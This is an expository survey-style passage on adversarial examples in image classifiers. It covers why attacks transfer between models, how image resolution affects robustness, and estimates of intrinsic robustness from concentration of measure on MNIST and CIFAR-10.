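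Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, summarise an analysis in which Demontis and colleagues identify three influences on transfer. The first two, which appear in the formula above, are the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's gradient. The third is the variability of the source's loss surface. A complex model with little regularisation tends to have large input gradients, which make it an easy target. If its loss surface also varies a lot between training runs, it is a poor source, because the attack relies on details that other models do not share.

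Szegedy's linear classifiers show that the effect of complexity can be hard to isolate. Perturbations from the classifier with the lightest weight decay gave the two neural networks errors of only 2% and 3.9%, while those from the classifier with the heaviest gave errors of 48.1% and 47%. This increase is consistent with simpler models being better sources. However, the heavily regularised classifier was also harder to fool, so its perturbations were more than twice as large, which would have raised the errors anyway.

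### Counting shared directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many perpendicular directions lead to adversarial examples, and how many of those directions are shared by two models. The more such directions each model has, the more likely the two models are to share some.

Their most productive method uses only the gradient g of the source model's loss. If the loss must rise by γ to change the label, the method looks for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations of length ε as possible, each of which raises the loss by at least γ.

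1. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation of length ε succeeds if its cosine with g is at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖). (The published paper prints this fraction upside down.)
2. For any set of perpendicular directions, the squares of their cosines with g add up to at most 1.
3. If k directions each have a cosine of at least α, then kα² ≤ 1, so k is at most 1/α². It also cannot exceed the number of dimensions.
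4. One can always choose directions that reach this limit, rounded down to a whole number, by spreading them evenly around g.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" (Tramèr et al., 2017) found an average of 44.3 orthogonal adversarial directions for one fully connected network on MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 5. On average, 24.9 of these also fooled a deeper network, which the paper describes as a shared adversarial space of about 25 dimensions. For a pair of convolutional networks, the average was 15.2 directions, of which 2.2 transferred.

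The 25 shared directions need not be 25 separate weaknesses, because the count measures how far the budget exceeds the minimum needed to cross the boundary. The distance to the boundary along the gradient is about γ/‖g‖, so the formula in step 3 is the square of the ratio of the budget to this distance. Doubling the budget therefore gives four times as many directions. Even a two-class linear classifier, whose output depends on only one direction, would have 100 perpendicular adversarial directions at a budget ten times the input's distance from the boundary. Each would have a component of 1/10 along the one direction that affects the output.

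Other searches by Tramèr and colleagues support this reading. In one, they found the best perturbation and then looked for another perpendicular to it, but the second did not fool the network. A different search, confined to the region around each image where the network is exactly linear, found an average of 2.6 perpendicular perturbations, of which 0.45 transferred. These perturbations fooled another network only 17% of the time, compared with about 95% for a single gradient step. An attack fitted closely to one network's boundary can be less likely to fool another network.

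*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also found that the distance to the boundary grows with each perpendicular direction added, with most of the growth over the first few directions. The number of adversarial directions at an image therefore depends on the perturbation size allowed.

### Boundaries that lie close together

Tramèr and colleagues compared boundaries more directly by moving from a test input along a straight line and recording where each model changed its label. Each line led towards the nearest test input of another class, towards an adversarial example, or towards a random input. The gap between two models is the difference between their distances to the boundary along the same line. They tested logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on digits and on DREBIN, a collection of harmful and harmless Android apps.

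For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the first boundary, in all three directions. An attack that goes a little past the source's boundary is therefore likely to cross the target's too. The gaps were much larger for adversarial perturbations from the support vector machine. The researchers attributed this to how they had trained it for ten classes.

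They repeated the comparison with an adversarially trained network as the target. The average gap between the two models' boundaries in adversarial directions rose from 0.32 to 0.63. Since the source model's boundary was 1.64 away, a perturbation of about 2.3 was typically enough to cross both, well below the budget of 5. Adversarial training of that period had barely moved the boundary, although it had made direct gradient attacks less effective. The result may not hold for networks trained against strong multi-step attacks.

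The models' boundaries were also close to each other in directions unrelated to attacks. This is not very surprising, since two accurate classifiers must both put the boundary somewhere between a 3 and the nearest 7. Their agreement in directions where the boundary is unusually near the input still needs explaining.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a simple perturbation that did not depend on any source model. They averaged all the 3s and, separately, all the 7s, then moved each digit by an ℓ2 distance of 4 along the line between the two averages, towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model (which uses products of pixel pairs), from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

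Some models convert an image into features and then apply a linear classifier to them. Shifting images along the direction between the class averages provably fools such a model on some inputs if the conversion roughly preserves that direction and the classifier's weights point partly along it. On the digits tested, the quadratic conversion met the condition, and every accurate quadratic classifier found had suitable weights. The convolutional network did not meet the condition, but it still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits.

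So the data alone can determine a perturbation that works against several kinds of model. But the direction between the average 3 and the average 7 is hardly a hidden pattern. Some of the shifted images show a faint trace of the other digit, although their true labels remain obvious. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the same directions fool different models than that those models share the imperceptible patterns Ilyas and colleagues describe.

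### A dataset on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether two accurate but fragile models must share adversarial examples. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to separate 3s from 7s. On the ordinary digits, perturbations of length 4 transferred between the models more than 60% of the time.

They then added a mark to two pixels in the middle of every image. In a 3, one of these pixels had a positive value and the other a negative one. In a 7, both had the same sign. The product of the two values therefore predicts the label perfectly, but neither value alone predicts it. A linear model adds up pixel values, so it cannot use the mark, while a quadratic model can multiply them and came to rely on the mark.

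Both models remained fragile. The usual gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing the sign of both central pixels fooled the quadratic one, although changing one pixel is enough to change the product's sign. Neither attack worked on the other model, and fooling both required combining the two perturbations. For attacks to transfer, the models therefore also have to depend on the same features, because fragility and shared training data are not enough.

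Partial failures may have a similar cause. Hsain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Waseda and co-workers, which found that the same adversarial example can make different models choose different wrong labels. Liu's targeted attacks are less direct evidence of this. A perturbation may weaken the evidence for "ox" in two networks whose next most likely labels differ. The networks would then share the features that support the true label, but not necessarily those that determine which wrong label they choose.

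### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly over models with separate training data and over the choice of wrong label.

| Explanation | Separate data from the same source | Different architectures | Same wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on every classifier | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Predictive but fragile patterns | Transfer | Transfer if both learn the patterns | Often |
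| Nearly linear networks | Transfer | Transfer between nearly linear models | Usually |
| Leftover random weights | Almost none | Almost none | Only by chance |
| Too few examples, in Schmidt's Gaussian model | Almost none | Transfer if they share the same few examples | Two classes only |

The theorems about every classifier prove that for each classifier, there is a small perturbation that fools it. That perturbation may differ from one classifier to the next, so the theorems do not predict whether perturbations transfer between models.

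Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the unit cube, except that the first two values are both above one half in class +1 and both below it in class −1. One classifier uses only the first value and another uses only the second, and both are perfectly accurate. Each class fills a quarter of the cube, so its density bound is 4, and Shafahi's argument guarantees that at least 97.6% of each class is vulnerable for either classifier at an ℓ2 budget of 1. But the gradient attack on the first classifier changes only the first value, so it never changes the second classifier's prediction.

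A perturbation that changes both values would fool both classifiers, and it needs a length of at most about 0.71. This fits Fawzi and colleagues' result that classifiers which mostly agree share adversarial perturbations. But someone attacking the first classifier has no reason to look for the longer, shared perturbation. If transfer is common in practice, its cause must be something the models share beyond the limits that apply to all of them.

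Leftover random weights cannot explain why attacks transfer, because separately trained networks do not share them. They could still account for many of the attacks that do not transfer. Szegedy's and Liu's smallest perturbations transferred poorly, as did the ones Tramèr's team fitted to a single linear region and Nakkiran's larger ones. An attacker looking for the shortest route across a decision boundary will use any weakness the network has, whether or not other networks share it.

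When vulnerability comes from a shortage of training data, attacks can fail to transfer between models trained on different examples. This happens in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, with 3,072 values per example, when two averaging classifiers are trained on one example each. An attack computed on one classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 reduces that classifier's accuracy from 99% to 1%, but leaves the other's at about 98%. Each classifier's weights are mostly noise from its own example, and the two sets of noise are unrelated. The classifiers share only the true pattern, which is too strong for this budget to reverse.

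MNIST networks do share weaknesses across separate training sets, so noise in the training sample cannot explain all of their fragility. It may explain some of it, since Szegedy's longer perturbations transferred much better within a half than between halves. (The computationally hard task of Bubeck and colleagues makes the opposite prediction. Every ordinary learner would use the one easy value, and an attack that erased it would transfer perfectly.)

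The transfer of attacks between networks trained on separate data fits only one of two theorems about training. Vardi and colleagues studied perpendicular training points, for which the harmful direction is a sum of the points, each multiplied by its label. Two networks trained on separate points would have perpendicular sums, so attacks should not transfer. Frei and colleagues studied data that form clusters. Networks trained on separate samples from the same clusters would have nearly the same harmful direction, so attacks should transfer.

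Fragile patterns and near-linearity are harder to separate as explanations because both predict transfer between models trained on separate data. Goodfellow illustrates this with two logistic regression models that learned similar weights from different subsets of 3s and 7s. The similarity supports the linear account, but it equally supports the view that the data contain patterns any learner will find.

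Targeted attacks are more informative than untargeted ones. If ImageNet networks all behaved like one linear classifier, an attack that always produced the chosen label on one network should often produce it on another. The observed success rates of 0% to 4% are strong evidence against that simple version, and also evidence against the idea that an attack on a single network consists mainly of patterns that other networks associate with the target class. But when Liu and colleagues optimized a perturbation to produce the chosen label on four networks at once, a fifth network also gave that label up to 46% of the time. Networks must therefore rely on some of the same evidence for particular classes, even if an attack on one network makes little use of it.

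It is uncertain whether that evidence is of the faint kind. A perturbation with an RMS change of 30 out of 255 can contain visible parts of the target class, and a robust classifier might respond to those too. The experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on perturbed images with wrong labels is more convincing here, because it limited perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of only 0.5.

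The fragile-pattern account can also fit almost any transfer rate after the fact, because its supporters can say that models learned the same patterns when an attack transfers and different ones when it fails. Testing it requires a separate measure of what the models learned. Ilyas and colleagues attempted such a test with five architectures. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial tasks, transfer rose as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike, but this result supports an explanation based on how networks store features as much as one based on the data.

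Transfer experiments also can't show whether a weakness comes from the data or from the way networks are trained, because the models usually shared both. Nearly all of them were trained on labelled images to make few errors on ordinary inputs. When Li and colleagues varied the training method, attacks transferred poorly. Many networks can therefore share a weakness even if the data doesn't make it inevitable for every classifier.

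## Shafahi et al.'s experiments on image size and image complexity

Varying image size separates the effect of the data from the effect of training more cleanly than transfer does. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged a set of images without adding any information. Apart from a difference in scale, enlarging the images cannot change how robust the best possible classifier is. If networks trained on the enlarged images are easier to fool, the cause must be the networks or their training.

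### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the 28 × 28 MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. The digits grew to 56 × 56 pixels for b = 2 and 112 × 112 for b = 4, which raised the number of dimensions from 784 to 3,136 and 12,544. The team trained a separate network for each size, changing only the fully connected layer to fit the larger input, and attacked each network with ℓ2 perturbations of increasing length.

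The networks for larger digits were far easier to fool after ordinary training but harder to fool after adversarial training. With adversarial training, the curve of accuracy against perturbation length was twice as wide for 56 × 56 digits as for the originals, and twice as wide again for 112 × 112. Each curve stayed high up to a critical length and then dropped steeply.

We would expect twice the width if the task were equally hard at every size. Enlarging a digit repeats every pixel value b² times, which multiplies both the digit's ℓ2 length and the distance between any two digits by b.

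### Theorem 5

Suppose that, for every classifier of the original digits, at least a share p of class c has an adversarial example within ε. Then, by Theorem 5, for every classifier of the enlarged digits, at least a share p of that class has one within bε. The converse is also true.

To prove the first direction, we enlarge the image:

1. Take any classifier F of the enlarged digits. Build a classifier of the original digits that enlarges its input and then applies F.
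2. By assumption, perturbations of length at most ε fool this combination on at least a share p of the class.
3. Enlarging a perturbed digit copies each change into b² pixels, which multiplies the perturbation's length by b. Perturbations of length at most bε therefore fool F on the same digits.

To prove the converse, we shrink it:

1. Take any classifier f of the original digits. Build a classifier of the enlarged digits that averages each block into one pixel and then applies f.
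2. By assumption, perturbations of length at most bε fool this combination on at least a share p of the class.
3. The square of the average of b² changes is at most 1/b² times the sum of their squares. The perturbation that reaches f therefore has a length of at most ε, and it fools f.

So the best possible robust accuracy on the enlarged digits at a budget of bε equals the best possible on the originals at ε. The argument works for any set of images enlarged this way. It also works in the ℓ∞ norm, with the same budget for both image sizes, because neither copying nor averaging can increase the largest change to a pixel.

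Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the growing weakness of the ordinary networks comes from their training, not from a limit in the data, and this follows directly from the theorem. They also write that the density bound U_c grows exactly fast enough to cancel the effect of the larger budget in Theorem 2. This cannot be literally true, because the copied pixels confine the enlarged digits to a 784-dimensional slice of a larger cube, which makes U_c infinite. Theorem 5 still holds because its proof does not use U_c.

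### Why ordinary training does worse on larger images

A linear classifier does not necessarily become more robust when the digits are enlarged. Suppose it gives a certain weight to one pixel of the original digit. If we spread that weight evenly over the pixel's b² copies in the enlarged digit, the boundary is b times as far away. If we put all the weight on one copy, the boundary is as close as before. The two classifiers give identical scores on every unperturbed digit, so ordinary accuracy provides no reason to prefer the robust one.

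Random starting weights make the network easier to attack, because an attacker can exploit any part of them that cancels out within a block. These parts lie in the unused directions that Melamed and colleagues studied, which number 11,760 at 112 × 112 pixels.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) calculated how fast the effect grows in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Designers usually initialize a network's weights with a typical size of 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit, to keep signal strength steady from layer to layer. An attacker who shifts all n values by ε can then change a unit's output by about n × ε/√n, or ε√n. The weights would have to shrink as 1/n to stop this change from growing with n. They proved that this √n growth also holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional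 ones.

They then enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs by copying pixels, from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256. After ordinary training, the networks' gradients still grew with √n. Adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, though by then ordinary accuracy had begun to fall. Adversarially trained networks with the same ordinary accuracy were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes. This agrees with the result on digits and extends it to more complex images.

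Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, avoided the change of scale by adding a plain grey border to each MNIST digit. The border leaves all distances between digits unchanged, and a classifier can crop it off, so the best possible robustness at any ε stays the same. But as the border widened, ordinarily trained convolutional networks failed at smaller ℓ2 perturbations, until the effect levelled off.

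*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images by interpolation and found a less regular relationship between image size and robustness. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but under most of the attacks it was also poor for very small images.

### What the doubled curves leave open

Shafahi and colleagues suspect that their adversarially trained digit networks were close to the limit that applies to every classifier. They suspect this because the curves doubled in width, as Theorem 5 predicts for the limit, and accuracy dropped suddenly, as one would expect from Theorem 2.

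Neither is good evidence. Any network for the original digits, however fragile, can classify the enlarged digits if each b-by-b block is first averaged into one pixel. Fooling this combination requires exactly b times the perturbation that fools the original network. If the original fails at a distance of 0.1, the versions for 56 and 112 pixels fail at 0.2 and 0.4, and the curve doubles in width each time. The doubling therefore suggests that the networks learned from adversarial training to treat the copies as one pixel, but it doesn't show how much better another classifier could do.

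Accuracy drops suddenly whenever most images lie at about the same distance from the classifier's boundary, whether or not a better boundary exists. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, this happens to a classifier trained on one example, although a classifier trained on 14 is far more robust.

The curves are also only upper bounds on robust accuracy, from a single attack of 100 steps.

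### Digits and photographs with the same number of dimensions

Shafahi and colleagues compared the 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 to separate the effect of dimension from that of image type. The two sets have nearly the same number of dimensions (3,136 for the digits and 3,072 for the photographs), and both have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

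Shafahi et al. attribute the difference between datasets more to image complexity than to dimension. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged digit are nearly always alike, so the digits occupy a tiny part of the cube and U_c is very large. Photographs vary in many more ways, which should make U_c smaller and the guarantee of adversarial examples stronger. Shafahi et al. therefore infer that at least part of the gap comes from a tighter limit on the robustness of every CIFAR-10 classifier.

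The experiment shows that the number of dimensions cannot explain the gap, but it is much weaker evidence for the explanation based on U_c, because Shafahi et al. did not measure U_c for either dataset. For Theorem 2 to guarantee anything at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, U_c would have to be below about 9.5, and even a slight restriction on the pixel values raises it far above that. CIFAR-10 may well have a lower density than enlarged digits in some useful sense, but we cannot use the theorem to derive a prediction about these networks from that difference.

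Matching the dimensions also affects the size of the gap in ℓ2, which depends partly on how large the digits are made. By Theorem 5, enlarging the digits to 56 pixels a side doubles the perturbation that the best classifier can withstand. Enlarging them to 112 pixels would have doubled it again without changing their complexity. The direction of the result is not in doubt, since no defence at the time made CIFAR-10 networks nearly as robust as those for ordinary MNIST digits.

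Other measurements only partly support the idea that photographs are more complex than handwritten digits. Haldar and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions in which each dataset varies locally. Two methods based on distances between neighbouring images gave 13 to 15 for MNIST and 28 to 32 for CIFAR-10. A third, based on the main directions of variation around each image, reversed the order, giving 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10.

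Distance between classes may matter more. Yang and colleagues found that differently labelled images are much closer together in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST, which leaves less room for a robust boundary. Robustness also generalises poorly from training images to new ones in CIFAR-10 networks, so some of the difference in robustness between the datasets probably reflects the difficulty of learning, but the comparison cannot separate these causes.

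### The same photographs at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged-digit test inconclusive because its images are so simple. In June 2026 they reported an experiment in which they instead shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the subject stayed the same but the larger versions had more detail.

They used three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one. For every dataset and image size, they trained four network designs in four ways, for a total of 192 networks. The four ways were ordinary training, adversarial training, and two methods that cleaned the input first, one by JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network.

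For each image, Shafahi et al. searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the network. They measured its size by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per colour value, and recorded the MSE needed to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each image size, this MSE fell steadily as the images grew.

The ℓ2 length of a perturbation is √(n × MSE), where n is the number of colour values in the image. At every image size, the most robust Food-30 network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. At 64 pixels a side, n is 12,288 and the MSE was 3.16 × 10⁻⁴, so the length was 1.97. At 400 pixels, n is 480,000 and the MSE was 5.68 × 10⁻⁵, so the length was 5.22. The attacker needed a smaller change to each value in the larger images, but a perturbation 2.65 times as long. If the larger images had been copies of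 the smaller ones with repeated pixels, the best classifier would have withstood a perturbation 6.25 times as long, the ratio of 400 to 64.

| Dataset | MSE at 64 pixels (millionths) | MSE at 400 pixels (millionths) | Fall in MSE | ℓ2 at 64 pixels | ℓ2 at 400 pixels | Rise in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | 316 | 56.8 | 5.6-fold | 1.97 | 5.22 | 2.65-fold |
| VegSeed | 667 | 43.2 | 15-fold | 2.86 | 4.55 | 1.6-fold |
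| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 3.08 | 23-fold | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.3-fold |

The fall on VegSeed is exaggerated because the most robust network was not always the same one. An adversarially trained EfficientNet was unusually robust at 64 pixels, but its MSE fell about tenfold by 128 pixels. The adversarially trained ResNet-50's MSE fell only 5.6-fold over the whole range, as it did on Food-30.

Targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen wrong label, also became easier as image size increased. On Food-30 they needed 3.6 times the MSE of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels, and 2.6 times at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had proved that the extra perturbation should become negligible in high dimensions, but their proof uses the same density bound as Theorem 2, so it does not guarantee this for photographs.

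### Which yardstick to use

The larger Food-30 images are more vulnerable as measured by the root mean square change per value, which fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, but less vulnerable as measured by ℓ2 distance.

There is a good case for holding the change per value fixed, and so letting the ℓ2 budget grow with the image's side length. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this keeps the ratio of image strength to perturbation strength constant. They think the eye responds to something like that ratio, although the fineness of the pattern also matters.

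Research on randomized smoothing, a certified defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, supports the same choice. If independent noise of size σ is added to each pixel of an enlarged image, averaging each b × b block reduces the noise to σ/b. A classifier can then tolerate noise b times as strong, so the certified ℓ2 radius is b times as large. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) argues similarly that photographs remain recognisable under stronger noise at higher resolution.

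If an image were enlarged by copying its pixels and each value still changed by the same amount, the MSE would stay the same. If the ℓ2 distance stayed fixed, the MSE would fall 39-fold as the image's sides grew from 64 to 400 pixels. The guarantee in Theorem 2 would follow this second pattern if U_c did not change with image size, but the same study's estimates of class volume suggest that U_c rises steeply. The most robust networks fell between the two patterns. Some ordinary networks did worse than both, including the ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, whose MSE fell about 130-fold.

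### What shrinking the image first would achieve

The fall in MSE cannot come from a limit that the data place on every classifier. Only half of Theorem 5 carries over to real photographs, but that half is enough. We can always classify a large photograph by averaging it down to a small one and passing it to the network for small images. A perturbation of the large photograph must then have at least the same MSE as one that fools the small network. For Food-30 at 400 pixels, this would require an ℓ2 distance of about 12.3, compared with the 5.22 that fooled the network trained at that size. (The calculation assumes that block averaging gives nearly the same small images as the interpolation in the experiment.)

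The networks for smaller images were usually less accurate on unperturbed images. The large-image networks may have gained accuracy by using fine detail that is easy to alter. The ResynthDB results fit this explanation, since the traces that distinguish one image generator from another are probably faint. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also suggest that the effect is stronger when a task depends on weak cues. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) makes the related point that people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that need the extra resolution.

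The network's input size does not fully explain the results. One of the four designs used CLIP, which receives every image at 224 × 224 pixels, so the smaller images were enlarged and the 400-pixel ones shrunk before they reached the network. After ordinary training, its MSE still fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB, although the number of values entering the network had not changed. The larger originals contained more detail, and they also allowed finer perturbations if the attacker altered the images before resizing.

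Haldar and colleagues interpret a similar result differently. They trained ordinary networks to distinguish dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side, and the networks for larger images were more vulnerable to attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget. They estimated that the images vary in about the same number of dimensions at each size, so they attribute the added vulnerability to the growing number of unused dimensions. But such estimates depend mostly on large differences between images and could easily miss fine detail that a classifier uses.

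### How strong the adversarial training was

In their 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used an unusual form of adversarial training. They trained an ordinary network further on clean and attacked images, but stopped each attack as soon as the network gave a wrong label. The network therefore trained on images that had only just crossed its decision boundary, rather than on the worst perturbations within a fixed budget. Each attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had that ℓ2 length, as is usual, the attack could move an image by at most 2 at any resolution. To keep the change per value constant, that limit would have to grow to 12.5 at 400 pixels.

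Adversarial training still had a large effect on Food-30, where it multiplied the ResNet-50's ℓ2 distance by 4.8 at 64 pixels and by 5.7 at 400. It worked less well on ResynthDB, where the most robust network at 400 pixels was a CLIP model that used JPEG compression and no adversarial training.

Other adversarially trained networks have not lost robustness at higher resolution. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tested strongly trained networks on images from 192 to 384 pixels per side. Ordinary accuracy and ℓ∞ robust accuracy both rose significantly with image size. ℓ2 robust accuracy also rose, but only marginally, when the ℓ2 budget grew in proportion to the side length. These tests changed the image size without retraining the network, so they do not repeat the 2026 experiment.

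Several years earlier, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues came closer to repeating the experiment. They collected about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 pixels a side, and trained networks on these and on shrunken copies. Without strong adversarial training, vulnerability again grew with image size. But adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so they gained more from the extra detail than they lost to the extra dimensions.

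## How tight a limit real image data set

Experiments on image size show how networks behave, but not how close they come to the best any classifier could achieve. Several groups have tried to compute that limit from the images themselves.

### Looking for the least exposed errors

If a classifier mislabels every image in a region E, an attacker with budget ε can cause a mistake on every image in the ε-expansion of E. For classifiers that mislabel at least a share α of ordinary images, the lowest possible error under attack is therefore

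the minimum of μ(E_ε) over all regions E with μ(E) ≥ α,

where μ is the probability of a region and E_ε is its expansion. Subtracting this minimum from 1 gives the intrinsic robustness of these classifiers. The calculation uses the error-region definition of a mistake.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated this minimum for real datasets. They estimated the probability of a region under μ by counting the dataset images inside it, because μ is unknown for photographs. They considered only regions built from simple shapes, because searching every possible region is infeasible. For ℓ∞ attacks, E was everything outside a set of boxes, and for ℓ2 attacks it was a union of balls. They proved that the estimate from the best such region approaches the true minimum as the number of shapes grows, provided the number of images grows fast enough.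 Regions defined by a neural network worked badly because results on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

The search with boxes has four steps:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded areas come first.
2. Sort the most crowded images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region, and adjust the number of images in the clusters until the region holds about a share α of the data.
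4. Expand the region by ε and count the test images inside it.

The boxes keep the errors away from crowded areas, where even a small expansion would take in many images.

On CIFAR-10, the search found a region containing 5.9% of the test images, which rose to 18.1% when the region was expanded by 8/255. A classifier that misclassified only the images in this region would have a robust accuracy of about 82%. The best-known adversarially trained network of the time, by Madry and colleagues, reached 47%. It also made more errors on unperturbed images (12.7%), but raising α to match still gave an estimate of 71%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the estimate was 91.7% and Madry's network reached 89.3%, so Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that this network was close to the limit.

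### A better search

A better search overturned the conclusion about MNIST. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) looked for error regions among half-spaces, which are the regions on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces are the best possible regions for some Gaussian distributions, and they are easy to expand. The ℓ∞ distance from a point x outside the half-space w·x + b ≤ 0 to the half-space is (w·x + b) divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so the expansion is another half-space.

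Their algorithm computes the directions in which the images vary most. It tries each as w, along with versions in which every weight is raised to some power, and places the boundary so that a share α of the images falls on one side. It then keeps the half-space whose expansion adds the fewest images.

The brightest 5% of photographs, for example, would make a robust error region. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so only photographs within 8/255 of the cutoff can be moved into the region.

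The table gives the estimates converted to robust accuracy. The half-space figures for ℓ2 come from the simpler method of Gilmer and colleagues, which Mahloujifar's team ran for comparison. The last row shows the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained adversarially.

| Dataset and budget | Minimum ordinary error | Boxes or balls | Half-spaces | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1% | 92.8% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
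| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 5% | 81.9% | 93.7% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 5% | 71.2% | 92.7% | – |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | 1% | 97.8% | 96.1% | 80.0% (at 1.5) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.49 | 5% | 94.2% | 94.1% | 70.9% (at 0.5) |

Prescott and colleagues also tested both ℓ∞ searches on artificial 784-dimensional Gaussian data, for which the lowest possible error under attack is known exactly. With α = 5% and ε = 1, it is about 26%. The half-space search gave 26.4% and the box search 89.8%.

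A failed or restricted search can only overstate the minimum error under attack. The table therefore shows the robustness that particular error regions reach, and the true maximum may be higher. Sampling error could push an estimate the other way, but Prescott's team counted about 30,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, so the standard error is only about 0.14 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, for perturbations of size 8/255, concentration of measure does not force a classifier with 5% ordinary error to have more than about 6.3% error under attack. The theorems that derive vulnerability from a few ordinary mistakes therefore explain almost none of the 53% error of Madry's network under attack.

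This does not show that anyone could build a classifier with 93.7% robust accuracy. The imagined classifier is right everywhere outside E because the calculation gives it the true labels there. If we shuffled the labels of all the images, the estimate would stay the same, although no classifier could then predict the label of a new image. The method also cannot detect when classes lie very close together, because under the error-region definition a classifier that always gives the true label is perfectly robust even if two classes touch.

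### Errors on images that people find ambiguous

Leaving out the labels also lets the search choose errors that no sensible classifier would make. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) shows this for two Gaussian clusters, one per class. The most robust error region lies at the end of one cluster farthest from the other, where almost any method would get the label right.

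They therefore restricted the search to regions in which people also tend to disagree about the label. CIFAR-10H, a companion dataset, records how a number of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Zhang and Evans define an image's label uncertainty as

1 − (share who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

If 90% of people choose "cat", the official label, and 10% choose "dog", the image's uncertainty is 0.2. The uncertainty is 1 if people split evenly between the two labels and 2 if everyone chooses the same wrong label. More than 80% of the test images have an uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% have one above 0.7.

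The images that the best robust networks misclassified had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images. Zhang and Evans required the error region to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, then searched for such regions using boxes and balls.

For classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error on CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans estimated a maximum robust accuracy of about 82% at 8/255, or about 90% without the label requirement. The best network they compared reached 66%. Ordinary errors account for 8 of the 34 points this network lost, concentration for about 2 more, and the label requirement for another 8, which leaves 16 unexplained. Zhang and Evans conclude that ambiguous images may explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does.

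The 82% figure is not a firm upper limit, though Zhang and Evans treat it as one. Their search over boxes only finds a region that reaches that level, and a better search might find one that exceeds it. Using half-spaces raised the earlier box estimate, which was coincidentally also about 82%, to nearly 94%. The requirement of 0.17 also comes from the mistakes of existing networks, so the estimate may not apply to a classifier that makes different mistakes.

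Another of their experiments suggests that the most ambiguous images account for little of the failure. They let the network of Carmon and colleagues decline to answer on the 2% of images with an uncertainty above 0.7. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% on all images to 60.4% on the rest. These figures imply that the network was right under attack on only about 15% of the ambiguous images, but it still failed on about 40% of the others.

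### Images that an attacker can make identical

The pairing argument that Dohmatob extended does use the labels. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived it from the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For a finite set of images from two equally common classes, the calculation has three steps:

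1. Link every two images from different classes that are at most 2ε apart. An attacker can move both to the midpoint, where they look identical.
2. Choose as many links as possible without using any image twice.
3. Count one unavoidable error per pair. The minimum error is the number of pairs divided by the number of images.

(Dohmatob's basic version links images that are at most ε apart, because it moves one image of the pair onto the other.)

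Suppose two oxen lie at positions 0 and 6 on a line, and two traffic lights at 7 and 16.

| ε | Linked positions | Pairs chosen | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 7 | 1 | 25% |
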